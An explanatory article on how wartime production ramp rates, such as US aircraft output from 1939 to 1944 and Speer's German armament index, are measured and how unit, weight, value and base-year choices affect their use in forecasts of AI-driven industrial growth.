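# Measuring industrial ramp rates: how wartime production figures translate into whole-economy growth

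## What a ramp rate measures and why AI forecasts use wartime figures

A ramp rate is the speed at which production of something rises. It is expressed as an annual multiplier (this year's output divided by last year's) or a doubling time (how long output takes to double at a constant rate). The best-known ramps date from the Second World War, when the United States built a small aircraft industry into the world's largest. People who forecast the economic effects of AI now cite those ramps because they want to know how fast factories could produce robots, chips and machinery once AI can do most human work. But wartime figures usually describe a single product rather than the whole economy that a growth forecast covers.

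From 1939 to 1944, the weight of aircraft American factories built each year rose 64-fold. That is six doublings in five years, or one every ten months. The US economy takes a few decades to double. Whether we can infer from the aircraft figure that a whole economy could grow nearly as fast depends on what the figure measures, which year the count starts from, and what the rest of the country stopped making during those years.

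### Multipliers and doubling times

The two ways of stating a ramp rate carry the same information. If output multiplies by m every year, then after t years it has grown m^t-fold. The doubling time T is the point at which that growth equals 2, so m^T = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives, in years:

T = ln 2 ÷ ln m

Historical sources often give only the total rise over several years. A rise of F-fold over n years corresponds to an annual multiplier of F^(1/n). For the aircraft, a 64-fold rise over five years gives an annual multiplier of 2.3 and a doubling time of 0.83 years, or ten months.

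| Annual multiplier | Rise in one year | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 20% | 46 months | 2.5-fold |
| 1.5x | 50% | 21 months | 7.6-fold |
| 2x | 100% | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 2.8x | 180% | 8 months | 172-fold |
| 4.5x | 350% | 5.5 months | 1,845-fold |

Real industries have grown at rates from the top of this table to the bottom. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that production of wheeled robots, most of them robot vacuum cleaners, recently doubled about every 42 months, which is close to the top row. AI chips are in the middle, with production doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The bottom two rows are wartime rates, which Denain and Rivière put at 2.8x a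 year for American fighter planes and about 4.5x for American tanks. The last column shows why such rates are unlikely to last long. A country that made a thousand tanks a year and kept up 4.5x would be making 1.8 million a year five years later.

A doubling time calculated from two end points is an average, so it doesn't show how growth varied between them. Averaging yearly multipliers also requires a geometric mean. If output quadruples in one year and stays flat the next, it has grown fourfold in two years, which is 2x a year, not the 2.5x you get by simply averaging 4 and 1. The starting year matters too. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, starts from 1940 and gives a 45-fold rise in airframe weight over four years. That is a smaller total rise than 64-fold but a faster rate, 2.6x a year.

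Forecasts sometimes include another number that looks like a ramp rate but measures acceleration. Denain and Rivière compare the annual multiplier before and after a wartime shock. For American fighters, it rose from 1.25x to 2.8x, an acceleration of about 2.2 times. A reader who mistook that 2.2 for the annual multiplier would calculate a doubling time of ten and a half months, when production actually doubled every eight.

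### Yearly production and the accumulated stock

Production is a flow: so many aircraft a year. The aircraft that exist at a given moment are a stock, and the two can grow at very different speeds. The Aircraft Industries Association of America's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* (1945) lists 85,946 American military aircraft for 1943 and 96,369 for 1944, a rise of only 12%. Yet the total number built since the start of 1939 grew by 60% during 1944. (The number in service was much smaller, since crashes, combat and scrapping all subtract from a stock.)

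Early in a ramp, production grows faster than the stock. Suppose a country owns 1,000 robots and builds 100 this year, 200 the next and 400 the year after. Production doubles each year, while the stock grows by 10%, 18% and 31%, to 1,100, then 1,300, then 1,700. If production kept doubling, the stock would take several more years to approach a yearly doubling.

AI forecasts use both measures. Denain and Rivière track yearly production and find that output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months from a tiny base. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tracks the number of robots in the world, which most recently took six years to double. These figures do not conflict, because the first measures the flow of a new product and the second measures the stock of all robots, including old designs. GDP is also a flow, so a production ramp matches it more closely.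 The stock still matters because the machines in place this year limit what an economy can make next year.

### From one product to GDP

Fighter planes are one product of the aircraft industry, which is part of manufacturing, which is part of GDP. Each wider measure includes output that grew more slowly or shrank. By one common estimate, American manufacturing output tripled between 1938 and 1943, or grew by a factor of about 1.25 a year, with a doubling time of a little over three years. That estimate depends on how statisticians price the goods. Aircraft production could grow so much faster partly because it started so small. In 1939, by the Aircraft Industries Association of America's figures, aircraft plants made up 0.3% of the gross value of all American manufacturing facilities.

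The output of different industries is hard to add together because the industries sell to one another. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, describes the airframe plant as a place of final assembly, where workers fit engines, propellers and instruments that mostly come from other firms. It estimates that subcontractors did a fifth of airframe production and a third of engine production. Adding the value of the engines to the value of the finished aircraft would count the engines twice.

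An imaginary aircraft plant shows how economists deal with this. In its first year, the plant finishes 10 planes and sells them for $100,000 each. It buys $600,000 worth of engines, metal and instruments to build them. In the second year, it finishes 20 planes. All prices have risen by a fifth, so each plane now sells for $120,000. The plant has also stopped making its own wing sections and buys them from a subcontractor, which adds $10,000 per plane, at first-year prices, to its purchases.

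| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes finished | 10 | 20 | 2x |
| Gross output, at each year's prices | $1.0m | $2.4m | 2.4x |
| Gross output, at first-year prices | $1.0m | $2.0m | 2x |
| Purchases, at first-year prices | $0.6m | $1.4m | 2.3x |
| Value added, at first-year prices | $0.4m | $0.6m | 1.5x |

Gross output is the full value of what the plant ships, including the value of the inputs it bought. Value added is gross output minus purchased materials, parts and services, and the sum of value added over all industries is GDP. An index is a series scaled so that a chosen year equals 100. A deflator is a price index used to turn money values into quantities. Here the deflator rises from 100 to 120, so $2.4 million divided by 1.2 is $2 million at first-year prices.

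The same plant therefore grew 2.4x, 2x or 1.5x in the same year, depending on the measure, and all three figures are correct. Value added grew least because the wing work moved to another firm. If that subcontractor buys nothing from other firms, it adds $200,000 of value, which brings the two firms' total to $800,000, double the first year's $400,000. Their gross outputs add up to $2.2 million at first-year prices because that total counts the wings twice, once when the subcontractor ships them and again as part of the finished planes.

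Real accounts have the same shape. American makers of aircraft and parts shipped $279.5 million of products in 1939, according to the census figures that the Aircraft Industries Association reprinted. They spent $96.3 million on materials, fuel, electricity and contract work, which left $183.2 million of value added. (That subtraction leaves bought services such as insurance inside value added, so the census figure is somewhat larger than the industry's contribution to GDP.)

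Deflators are less simple in practice than in the imaginary plant, because the planes built in 1944 differed from those built in 1939. RAND's *Measuring Price and Productivity Change in the Aircraft Industry* derives its price indexes by treating pounds of airframe as the quantity of output. Under this method, a plane that weighs twice as much and costs twice as much shows no inflation, but if a plane costs more because it flies better at the same weight, the entire increase counts as inflation.

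### Industrial explosion and takeoff

An industrial explosion is a proposed feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical output grows ever faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains that this does not happen today because firms can build more machines but cannot manufacture the workers to run them, so extra factories would stand empty. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots able to do physical work would remove that limit, and Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could then double its physical output roughly every year. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because the prices used to calculate GDP collapse when machines make everything, including more machines.

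Steady yearly doubling would be very fast, but the growth rate would not be rising. Forethought points out that a self-reproducing stock of robots grows at a constant rate as long as robot technology stays the same and raw materials last. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. "Explosion" properly refers to growth that keeps speeding up in this way, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A single ramp rate assumes a constant pace, so it cannot describe such growth.

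Takeoff is a broader term for the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI that transforms the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* summarises the sceptics' view that two sets of bottlenecks would stretch takeoff over decades. Scarce computing power would slow the improvement of AI, and factory building times and regulations would slow its spread through the economy. The AI 2027 scenario forecasts much faster change, on the assumption that smarter researchers can overcome the first bottleneck by getting more out of the same computers. Numerical estimates are just as far apart. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter contrast one economist's estimate of a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years with an AI executive's expectation that infrastructure spending will reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030.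 Wartime ramps bear mainly on the sceptics' second bottleneck, because they are evidence of how quickly people have built and filled factories when they had to.

### Why forecasters turn to wartime cases

Robots have not yet built a robot economy, so forecasters need a substitute for direct evidence. Denain and Rivière reason that a robot able to replace a human worker at a fraction of the cost would meet nearly unlimited demand, and that money would then no longer be the constraint on production. They therefore look for cases where an outside shock forced manufacturers to make far more of a complicated physical good. Most of their main cases come from the Second World War.

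American aircraft production fits that description well. Demand rose suddenly, and Levenson puts employment across the industry at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. Money was plentiful, since the federal government, with some British help, financed 92% of the $3.8 billion expansion of aircraft plants between July 1940 and the end of 1944. There were also factories and firms to convert. Buick, Chevrolet and Ford made Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, and by the peak car companies managed half of all workers in engine plants.

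Wartime production is an imperfect guide to robot production, and the differences could push an estimate in either direction. A wartime government can order whole industries to change their product, whereas a robot maker would have to outbid other buyers for steel, machine tools and staff. But demand for machines that replace manual labour could be larger than any wartime order. Denain and Rivière note both points and leave open whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Management is another difference, because capable AI might loosen a limit that wartime companies faced. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later, and according to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion.

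A deeper difference is that wartime aircraft plants drew workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the country, while an industrial explosion would have to make its own inputs. A wartime ramp slows once the rest of the country has no more to supply. The wartime cases are therefore a better guide to the first years of a robot build-out, when people and existing factories still do most of the work, than to later years. Denain and Rivière limit their analysis to that early period.

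Applying a wartime figure to a whole economy takes several decisions, and their order matters. The estimator first chooses the unit, whether planes, pounds or dollars, then the base year and window, and then the prices used to combine unlike goods into one total. The estimator can then aggregate, weighting the ramping product by its share of the economy and subtracting whatever its factories and workers used to make. The next step is to compare the result with a bottom-up calculation, built from what each industry buys from the others. The estimator then has to ask how the cases were selected, since failed ramps seldom become famous, and can finally correct the AI forecast for the errors found in the earlier steps.

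## Choosing what to count: units, weight, capability or cost

American aircraft production rose 64-fold by weight between 1939 and 1944. The number of planes rose 16-fold if the 1939 count includes civil aircraft, and 45-fold if it doesn't. The implied doubling time therefore ranges from ten to fifteen months, depending on the measure.

| What is counted | 1939 | 1944 | Total rise | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
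|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft, civil and military | 5,856 | 96,369 | 16-fold | 1.75x | 14.8 months |
| Military aircraft only | 2,141 | 96,369 | 45-fold | 2.14x | 10.9 months |
| Value of output | $279.5m | $16,745m | 60-fold | 2.27x | 10.2 months |
| Weight | | | 64-fold | 2.30x | 10.0 months |

The counts and the money values come from the Aircraft Industries Association of America. Some accounts put the rise in value at 70-fold, which would shorten the doubling time to 9.8 months. Neither figure for the rise in value is very reliable, because the 1939 total uses 1939 prices, while the 1944 total values every plane at the unit costs of a single wartime month.

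A gap of five months between doubling times may not sound like much, but over five years it makes a fourfold difference to output.

### Civil aircraft in the starting count

In 1939 American factories made more civil planes than military ones, and most of the civil planes were small. Civil production fell to 985 planes in 1942 and to zero in 1943. A count of all aircraft therefore understates the growth in military production, because it includes thousands of light private planes at the start and none at the end.

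Statistical tables do not always make clear which aircraft they count. The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1956* gives totals of 26,277 aircraft for 1941 and 47,836 for 1942, a 1.8x increase, but only the 1941 total includes civil planes, 6,844 of them. Military production rose 2.5x that year, so a reader who used the totals would calculate a doubling time of 14 months instead of the military figure of nine.

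Disagreements between official sources matter much less. The association's 1945 handbook lists 96,369 military planes for 1944. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces tables that also covers experimental planes and planes built in Canada with American money, lists 95,272. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1960* (1960) repeats the lower figure. Switching from the earlier series to the later one changes the five-year doubling time by a few days.

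The 64-fold rise in weight probably starts from a total that includes civil aircraft. American factories produced 1,111 million pounds of military airframes and spare parts in 1944, so a 64-fold rise implies about 17 million pounds in 1939. If the 2,141 military planes accounted for all of that, they would have averaged about 8,100 pounds each, twice the 1940 average. Dividing the weight among all 5,856 aircraft gives about 3,000 pounds each, which is far more plausible. If so, the matching rise in units is the 16-fold one, and the average plane became about four times as heavy.

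### How heavier planes change the growth rate

Growth in total weight equals growth in the number of planes multiplied by growth in their average weight. If planes get heavier, total weight grows faster than the number of planes, sometimes much faster. Starting from 1940 excludes civil aircraft from the plane, engine and weight figures. *The Production Record* shows the following growth in the four measures.

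| Measure | Rise, 1940 to 1944 | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of military planes | 16-fold | 2.0x | 12.0 months |
| Total horsepower of engines | 27-fold | 2.3x | 10.1 months |
| Money value | 30-fold | 2.3x | 9.8 months |
| Airframe weight, with spare parts | 45-fold | 2.6x | 8.7 months |

The average weight of a military plane, including its share of spare parts, rose from about 4,000 pounds to 11,500 pounds, a 2.9-fold increase. Multiplying that by the 16-fold rise in the number of planes gives the 45-fold rise in total weight.

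Most of the change came from a shift in the mix of planes. An expanding air force needs to train pilots before it can use many bombers, so trainers made up almost half of American military plane production in 1941. By 1943 trained pilots were becoming available. Between 1943 and 1944, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, production of trainers fell from 19,942 to 7,578 while production of heavy bombers rose from 9,524 to 15,173. A heavy bomber's airframe weighed about ten times as much as a trainer's. The total number of planes produced rose by 12% that year, and their total airframe weight rose by 47%. At those rates, the number of planes would have taken more than six years to double, and the weight less than two.

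Levenson concluded in 1944 that weight was the right measure, both for this reason and because a count of planes ignores the spare parts that came with each one. Weight is closer to the amount of metal and work that went into a year's output, but it treats every pound of airframe as equal. The association's table of aircraft values applies the same unit costs to every year, so it can be used to estimate how much this matters. At those costs, a pound of airframe came to about $10.80 in 1941 and $9.60 in 1944. Since each model's cost is fixed, the fall can only reflect a change in the mix of models. Big planes cost less per pound, so weight exaggerated the growth in output a little.

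Unit counts understated the growth of American aircraft production, and weight somewhat overstated it. Value at fixed prices gives a figure between the two, but only if someone can work out what a new model is worth relative to an old one.

### Linking an old model to a new one

This problem, which statisticians call linking, arises whenever a factory replaces its product with a different one, as American bomber plants did towards the end of the war. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, gives the example of the B-24, a standard heavy bomber, and the B-29 that followed, which had a longer range, a larger payload, a pressurised cabin and a computer-based system for aiming its guns. Over their production runs, B-29s cost on average about three times as much as B-24s. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the whole price difference reflected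 better quality, but if it was worth less, part of the difference was inflation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country makes 1,000 B-24s in one year at $100,000 each. The next year it makes 400 B-24s at the same price and 600 B-29s at $300,000 each. Spending rises 2.2x, from $100 million to $220 million. The growth in bomber output depends on how many B-24s each B-29 counts for. If each counts for one, output doesn't grow at all.

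| B-24s per B-29 | Year 1 output, in B-24s | Year 2 output, in B-24s | Growth in output | Change in bomber prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | 2.2x |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2.2x | none |

Spending is the same in every row, so output growth multiplied by price growth is always 2.2x. At one to one, bomber output did not grow. At two to one, it would double in 18 months, and at three to one, in under 11 months.

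The weight given to a B-29 relative to a B-24 can determine whether measured output rose or fell. American factories completed 814 B-24s and 54 B-29s in January 1944, and 427 B-24s and 221 B-29s a year later. If each B-29 counts as one B-24, combined output of the two models fell by 25%. If it counts as two, output fell by 6%, and if it counts as three, output rose by 12%.

Choosing a unit of measurement implicitly sets the link between two products, such as how many heavy bombers one B-29 counts as. In a count of planes, a B-29 counts as one heavy bomber. By weight it counts as about two, since the average B-29 airframe weighed 48,000 pounds in 1944 and the average heavy bomber airframe weighed 24,000. By dollar value, using the average price over each production run, it counts as three.

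The relative capability of two bombers depends on the mission. The B-29 could reach Japan and return from bases that were too far away for a B-24. No number of B-24s could replace a B-29 on that mission, so there is no upper limit on how many B-24s it could count as. For a short flight with a light load, a B-29 might be worth hardly more than a B-24. An air force planner with one mission in mind can defend a particular ratio, but a statistician adding up bombers used for many missions can't.

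### Why the methods for cars and computers fail

Field describes two methods that government statisticians routinely use to account for new models when they calculate consumer prices. For cars, they ask manufacturers how much the new features added to production costs. If a new model costs $1,000 more and its better brakes account for $600 of that, they treat $600 as quality and $400 as inflation. For computers, they use hedonic regression, which compares the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as more memory. They then subtract the estimated value of the improvements from the change in price.

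Both methods rely on buyers being able to refuse a product. A car maker that spends $600 on brakes nobody wants will lose sales, so a feature that survives is probably worth roughly what it cost. The price of a computer with more memory is informative because customers could have bought one with less. Heavy bombers had a single customer, which took what its own planners had ordered. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), most aircraft contracts also reimbursed the maker's costs and added a fixed fee, so an expensive feature brought no commercial penalty. The price alone therefore can't show whether extra cost bought extra quality or came from haste and a shortage of skilled workers.

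Field's example also shows how costs can fall on every production line without any improvement overall. Suppose a plant cuts the cost of a B-24 from $200,000 to $100,000 as its workers gain experience. It then retools for the B-29, which costs $600,000 at first and $300,000 by the end. On almost any date, an observer would find costs falling. But if one B-29 counts as three B-24s, the last B-29 costs the same as the equivalent number of B-24s at their final price. If it counts as only two, it costs 50% more.

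This helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Ilzetzki followed individual aircraft models in individual plants and found that productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand. Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war. Ilzetzki avoids the linking problem by comparing each model with itself, while Field's measure includes the switches between products, when much of what workers had learned stopped being useful. Ilzetzki's result is the better guide to a factory that keeps making one design of robot. If robot designs change every year, the losses from changeovers matter as well.

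### What a count of finished planes leaves out

A plane entered the wartime statistics when the military accepted it at the factory, but many accepted planes still needed work before they could fight. Mass production requires a fixed design, but air forces in the desert, the Arctic and the Pacific kept asking for different equipment. The Army Air Forces therefore let the factories build standard models and sent the finished planes to modification centres, where workers added guns, armour, fuel tanks or radios. The first centre opened in January 1942, and 28 eventually operated, though never all at once.

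Employment figures make it hard to believe the widely repeated estimate that these centres took 25 to 50% of all the labour spent on building military aircraft. *The Production Record* puts their staff at a little over 45,000 at the peak, when the whole industry employed about 2.1 million. Levenson's figures agree, with modification centres, glider plants and makers of target aircraft together having less than 5% of the jobs at firms with direct government contracts. If the estimate were right, the labour needed per plane would be at least a third higher than factory records suggest, because those records cover only the standard model. Ilzetzki's data on hours per plane, for example, exclude modification.

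Some modification took place elsewhere. It made up 40 to 50% of the work in the Air Service Command's American repair shops at the end of 1943, and two large depots in Europe with about 28,000 men devoted most of their resources to it. Adding all 28,000 to the centres' staff gives only 73,000 people, far short of the roughly 700,000 needed for modification to reach even a quarter of the total. The high estimate may fit particular planes. Workers spent 8,000 hours modifying one aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. But the estimate is almost certainly too high for the whole industry, and an estimator should not correct a ramp rate by nearly that much.

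Spare parts distorted the figures more seriously, because officials and companies had a reason to neglect them. The White House wanted as many planes as possible, and manufacturers wanted a good record of deliveries. *The Production Record* describes companies that kept to schedule by making complete planes instead of parts. In May 1941 one fighter group reported that 30% of its planes could not fly for lack of spares. By that summer the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. Those planes still appear in the production count, although the right spare parts would have added more to the country's air power. The conflict between making planes and making spares lasted for years. In August 1943, when factories were completing about 530 B-24s a month, the Army ordered production cuts of up to 200 B-24s so that the factories could make spares.

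Leaving something out of a production count changes the measured growth rate only if its share of the total changes. Between 1941 and 1944, the weight of completed airframes rose 12.7-fold, or 13.0-fold with spare parts included. Spares made up a similar share of the total in both years, so leaving them out barely matters over that period. The omission matters more if a manufacturer skimps on spares during the ramp, because the unit count then rises faster than the supply of usable machines.

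Repairs and defects raise similar problems. A depot that repairs a damaged bomber adds a usable plane to the fleet, but the plane was counted as production when it was new and should not be counted again. A new plane counts in full on the day the military accepts it, even if it still needs months of corrections. The B-29 came close to this case. The Army rushed it into production and did much of its testing in combat. For much of the later part of the war, a modification centre in Birmingham, Alabama, with 8,000 to 9,000 workers, spent most of its capacity on B-29s.

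### Liberty ships

Unit counts can mislead even for the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built by the thousand to a design that hardly changed. The labour needed per ship fell so quickly that economists made the programme a classic example of learning by doing, in which workers and managers get faster through experience alone. Peter Thompson's 2001 study found that a large part of the gain came from equipment the yards added during the war, rather than experience. Earlier studies had left this equipment out. Lower quality explained a smaller part, as ships built in a hurry were more likely to develop cracks.

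Extra equipment leaves the ship count correct, since the yards did deliver those ships, but a forecaster can't assume that experience alone would produce the same growth in output. Lower quality makes the count overstate output, because a ship that cracks is less than a full unit of shipping. Ilzetzki also urges caution about early studies of learning in general, because military buyers tended to send orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest. High output was therefore partly a result of high productivity, and not only a cause of it.

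### Ukrainian drones

American aircraft became heavier and more expensive as production grew. Ukraine's first-person-view drones, by contrast, are small, and most cost a few hundred dollars. Ukraine makes millions of them each year. A pilot steers each drone through a video link, usually into a target, so most fly only once.

A million drones at $500 each are worth $500 million. The average American military plane of the Second World War cost about $150,000, or roughly $2.6 million at 2024 prices, so the drones are worth about as much as 190 of those planes. At their peak, American factories completed that many in less than a day. Counting both drones and planes as "aircraft" would make the drone programme look ten times as large as American production in 1944, even though it is worth only a small fraction as much.

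The choice of measure can affect growth rates just as much. A country might make 1,000 large drones at $1 million each and 10,000 small ones at $500 each in one year, then the same number of large drones and a million small ones the next, at the same prices. Its drone output would rise 91-fold in units and 1.5-fold in value. Both results are correct, but only the 1.5-fold rise indicates how much more the industry is producing in economic terms.

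For the small drones alone, units and value grow at the same rate as long as the model and its price stay fixed. If the price changes, the linking problem returns. Suppose the number of drones produced triples while the price falls from $500 to $400, so spending rises 2.4x. Real output has tripled if the drones are identical, but it has grown by less than 3x if the maker saved the money by fitting a worse camera.

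Single-use products also differ from the robots in AI forecasts because they never build up a working stock. A country has to keep making millions of drones just to maintain its supply. Drone output is good evidence of how fast factories can increase production of a cheap, simple product, but much weaker evidence of how fast they could do so for machines that cost thousands of times more.

### Matching the unit to the question

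Units are the right choice when the product stays the same, as with one bomber model from one plant. They also suit questions about a plant's pace, such as how long it takes to go from its fifth plane to its five-hundredth. Weight is better when the mix of sizes is changing and the question concerns metal, floor space or labour. Capability works if there is a single task with a measurable result, such as the tons of bombs a fleet can carry a given distance. Any estimate that will be converted into whole-economy growth has to use value at fixed prices, because planes, robots and steel have no other measure in common.

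From 1940 to 1944, aircraft output doubled every 8.7 months measured by airframe weight, every 9.8 months by value and every 12 months by number of planes. If a forecaster treats one of these measures as economic output, using weight instead of value makes the estimated AI takeoff faster, and using the plane count makes it slower. For robots, a unit count could be biased in either direction. It will understate growth if humanoid robots replace robot vacuum cleaners in the total, as it did for bombers, and overstate growth if cheap robots multiply faster than expensive ones, as it would for drones.

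## Choosing the base period and the window

After choosing a unit, an estimator has to choose the start and end dates for measuring growth. Albert Speer, who became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942, benefited from a flattering choice of dates. His ministry's index of armament production set output in January and February 1942 at 100. By July 1944 the index had reached 330, despite Allied bombing of German factories and railways. That rise implies a doubling time of about 17 months, and many observers called it a miracle.

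### How Speer's ministry built its index

Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) argue in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* that much of the miracle came from the way the ministry counted. Production was low in the first two months of 1942, and the ministry chose them as its base to make its later achievements look larger. If output in a normal month had been a quarter higher than in those two, the same July figure would represent a 2.6-fold rise and a doubling time of 21 months. Starting in 1942 also left out the considerable growth of 1938 to 1940, before Speer took office.

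Besides new weapons made in Germany, the index included output from occupied countries such as Poland, where armament production nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. It also included older equipment, such as planes repaired after minor damage, and these repairs were increasing. Repairing a plane takes far less work than building one, so a rising share of repairs makes production seem to grow faster than it did.

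The end date also affects the doubling time. Rolf Wagenführ, a German statistician who published his figures after the war, put armament production at 300 in the middle of 1944, relative to 100 at New Year 1942. By November 1944 the index had fallen to 260. Ending the window in November instead of at the peak lengthens the doubling time from 19 months to 25.

Much of the rise came in a late burst. According to *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, the index stood at 230 in February 1944, which means it had been doubling about every 20 months until then. Over the next five months it grew fast enough to double in ten months, and aircraft accounted for two thirds of the increase. February was probably another low base, because American bombers attacked all the major German aircraft factories late that month. German factories made 1,323 planes in February and 3,538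 in September, but most of the September planes were fighters, which are small.

Speer's officials took over aircraft production in February 1944 and claimed credit for the burst in output. But even the simplest fighter took six months to make, from raw material to finished machine, so most of the planes that left the factories by July depended on labour and materials that the Air Ministry had obtained earlier. In 1943 the ministry had found about 560,000 extra workers, many through the regime's forced-labour programme. To measure how long a decision to expand takes to produce results, an estimator has to start the window when the decision is made. Starting when deliveries begin to rise leaves out months of preparation and makes the ramp look faster.

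### Evidence from seven aircraft firms

Older histories mostly accepted the index as accurate. Wagenführ estimated that armament production tripled between New Year 1942 and mid-1944 while the number of workers rose by only 30%, which implies that output per worker more than doubled. Historians such as Richard Overy attributed this to Speer's reforms. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, limited design changes and made firms share their know-how. In May 1942 the government also replaced contracts that paid a firm's costs plus a percentage with fixed-price contracts, which let firms keep some of what they saved. In 1946 the economist Nicholas Kaldor called Speer's administration the "single great success" of the German war economy.

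Budraß and colleagues tested this account against the annual audits of seven firms that together made up about half of the German aircraft industry, which accounted for about 40% of armament production. The audits and other company records show that the important changes came much earlier. The aviation ministry switched to fixed prices in 1937, and in 1938 it ordered firms to concentrate on a few models, above all the Ju 88 bomber. Value added per manual worker rose by 17.3% in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2% in 1940 and by 6% in 1941. In 1942 and 1943, under Speer, it rose by less than 4% a year. Output kept growing largely because firms added equipment and people. Many of the new workers were foreign civilians or prisoners, and by March 1944 concentration camp prisoners made up 53% of the manual workforce at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant.

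These productivity figures use current prices, and aircraft prices were falling, so the real gains were larger than the percentages. Working hours per aircraft avoid that problem and show the same timing, with most of the saving coming before Speer took office. In October 1939 a Ju 88 took 100,000 hours to build. By August 1941 the average at three firms was about 15,300 hours, and two years later Junkers needed about 7,000.

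The aircraft industry is in one respect a weak test of Speer's reforms, because it stayed largely independent of his ministry until early 1944. Budraß and colleagues acknowledge that tanks and guns could have followed a different path. Their later article, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2009), limits its claim of continuous growth to aircraft "at least". Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, then revised the output and productivity series for the armament industry generally. They found no break in 1942, but domestic production and productivity both fell in 1941, which they attribute to the short-term effects of outsourcing and installing more equipment. The ministry's base period therefore came straight after the one bad year in a long expansion.

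Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, reached a similar view of the timing by a different method. On a logarithmic scale, where a constant growth rate appears as a straight line, German war production changed direction very little in 1942 and returned to the trend of late 1939 and 1940. Harrison also reprints a series for output per worker in munitions, which fell by 24% between 1939 and 1941. The series rose 2.1-fold from 1941 to 1944 but only 1.6-fold from 1939 to 1944, because part of the gain after 1941 made up for the earlier loss.

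### How the window changes the doubling time

German munitions production did grow during the war. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, independently estimated how quickly in a 1946 comparison of the main belligerents. He valued every country's weapons at 1944 American munitions prices. Harrison (1988) reprints his figures, which are in billions of dollars a year, in *Resource mobilization for World War II*.

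| | 1935–39 average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The American row contains doubling times from under six months to nearly seven years.

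| Window | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–44 | 10 months | 32 months |
| 1940–41 | 8 months | no growth |
| 1941–42 | 5.6 months | 24 months |
| 1942–43 | 13 months | 18 months |
| 1942–44 | 22 months | 24 months |
| 1943–44 | 83 months | 36 months |

Over the whole period, American production doubled three times as fast as German production. From 1942 to 1944 the two grew at nearly the same rate, and in the last year German production grew much faster. Without making an arithmetical mistake, a forecaster could argue for a fast AI takeoff by quoting the American figure for 1941–42, and a sceptic could respond with the one for 1943–44, when American mobilisation was almost complete.

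American growth rates start so high partly because the United States had hardly begun to rearm. In 1940 it produced a quarter as much as Germany in munitions, by value, from a much larger industrial base. Germany had already been expanding production for years. If we treat the 1935–39 average as the level of output in mid-1937, German output doubled every 27 months from then until 1940, and every 24 months from 1941 to 1944. Apart from the pause in 1941, the pace changed little, which fits Scherner and Streb's revised history.

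A small base also magnifies errors in the data. Goldsmith seems to have rounded most of the figures to the nearest half billion dollars, so the American total for 1940 could have been anything from 1.25 to 1.75 billion. This changes the doubling time for 1940–44 by only half a month either way, but together with the rounding of the 1941 figure, it means the doubling time for 1940–41 could be anywhere between six and nine months.

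### Starting from a normal year

One remedy is to start from a year when the industry was working normally. This is difficult for American wartime production because the war followed the Great Depression. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, compiled an index of American metalworking output, with 1929 as 100. The index fell to 23 in 1932, recovered to 93 in 1937, fell again to 61 in 1938 and reached 382 in 1944.

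| Starting year | Index | Rise to 1944 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 100 | 3.8-fold | 93 months |
| 1932 | 23 | 17-fold | 36 months |
| 1937 | 93 | 4.1-fold | 41 months |
| 1938 | 61 | 6.3-fold | 27 months |
| 1940 | 115 | 3.3-fold | 28 months |

Measuring from the Depression gives the largest total rise, 17-fold, but not the fastest rate, because the rise took twelve years. Between 1932 and 1937 output doubled every 30 months, almost as fast as during the war. But output in 1937 was still below its 1929 level, so firms could achieve most of that growth by restarting idle machines and rehiring workers. Such growth is poor evidence of how quickly an economy can build new capacity.

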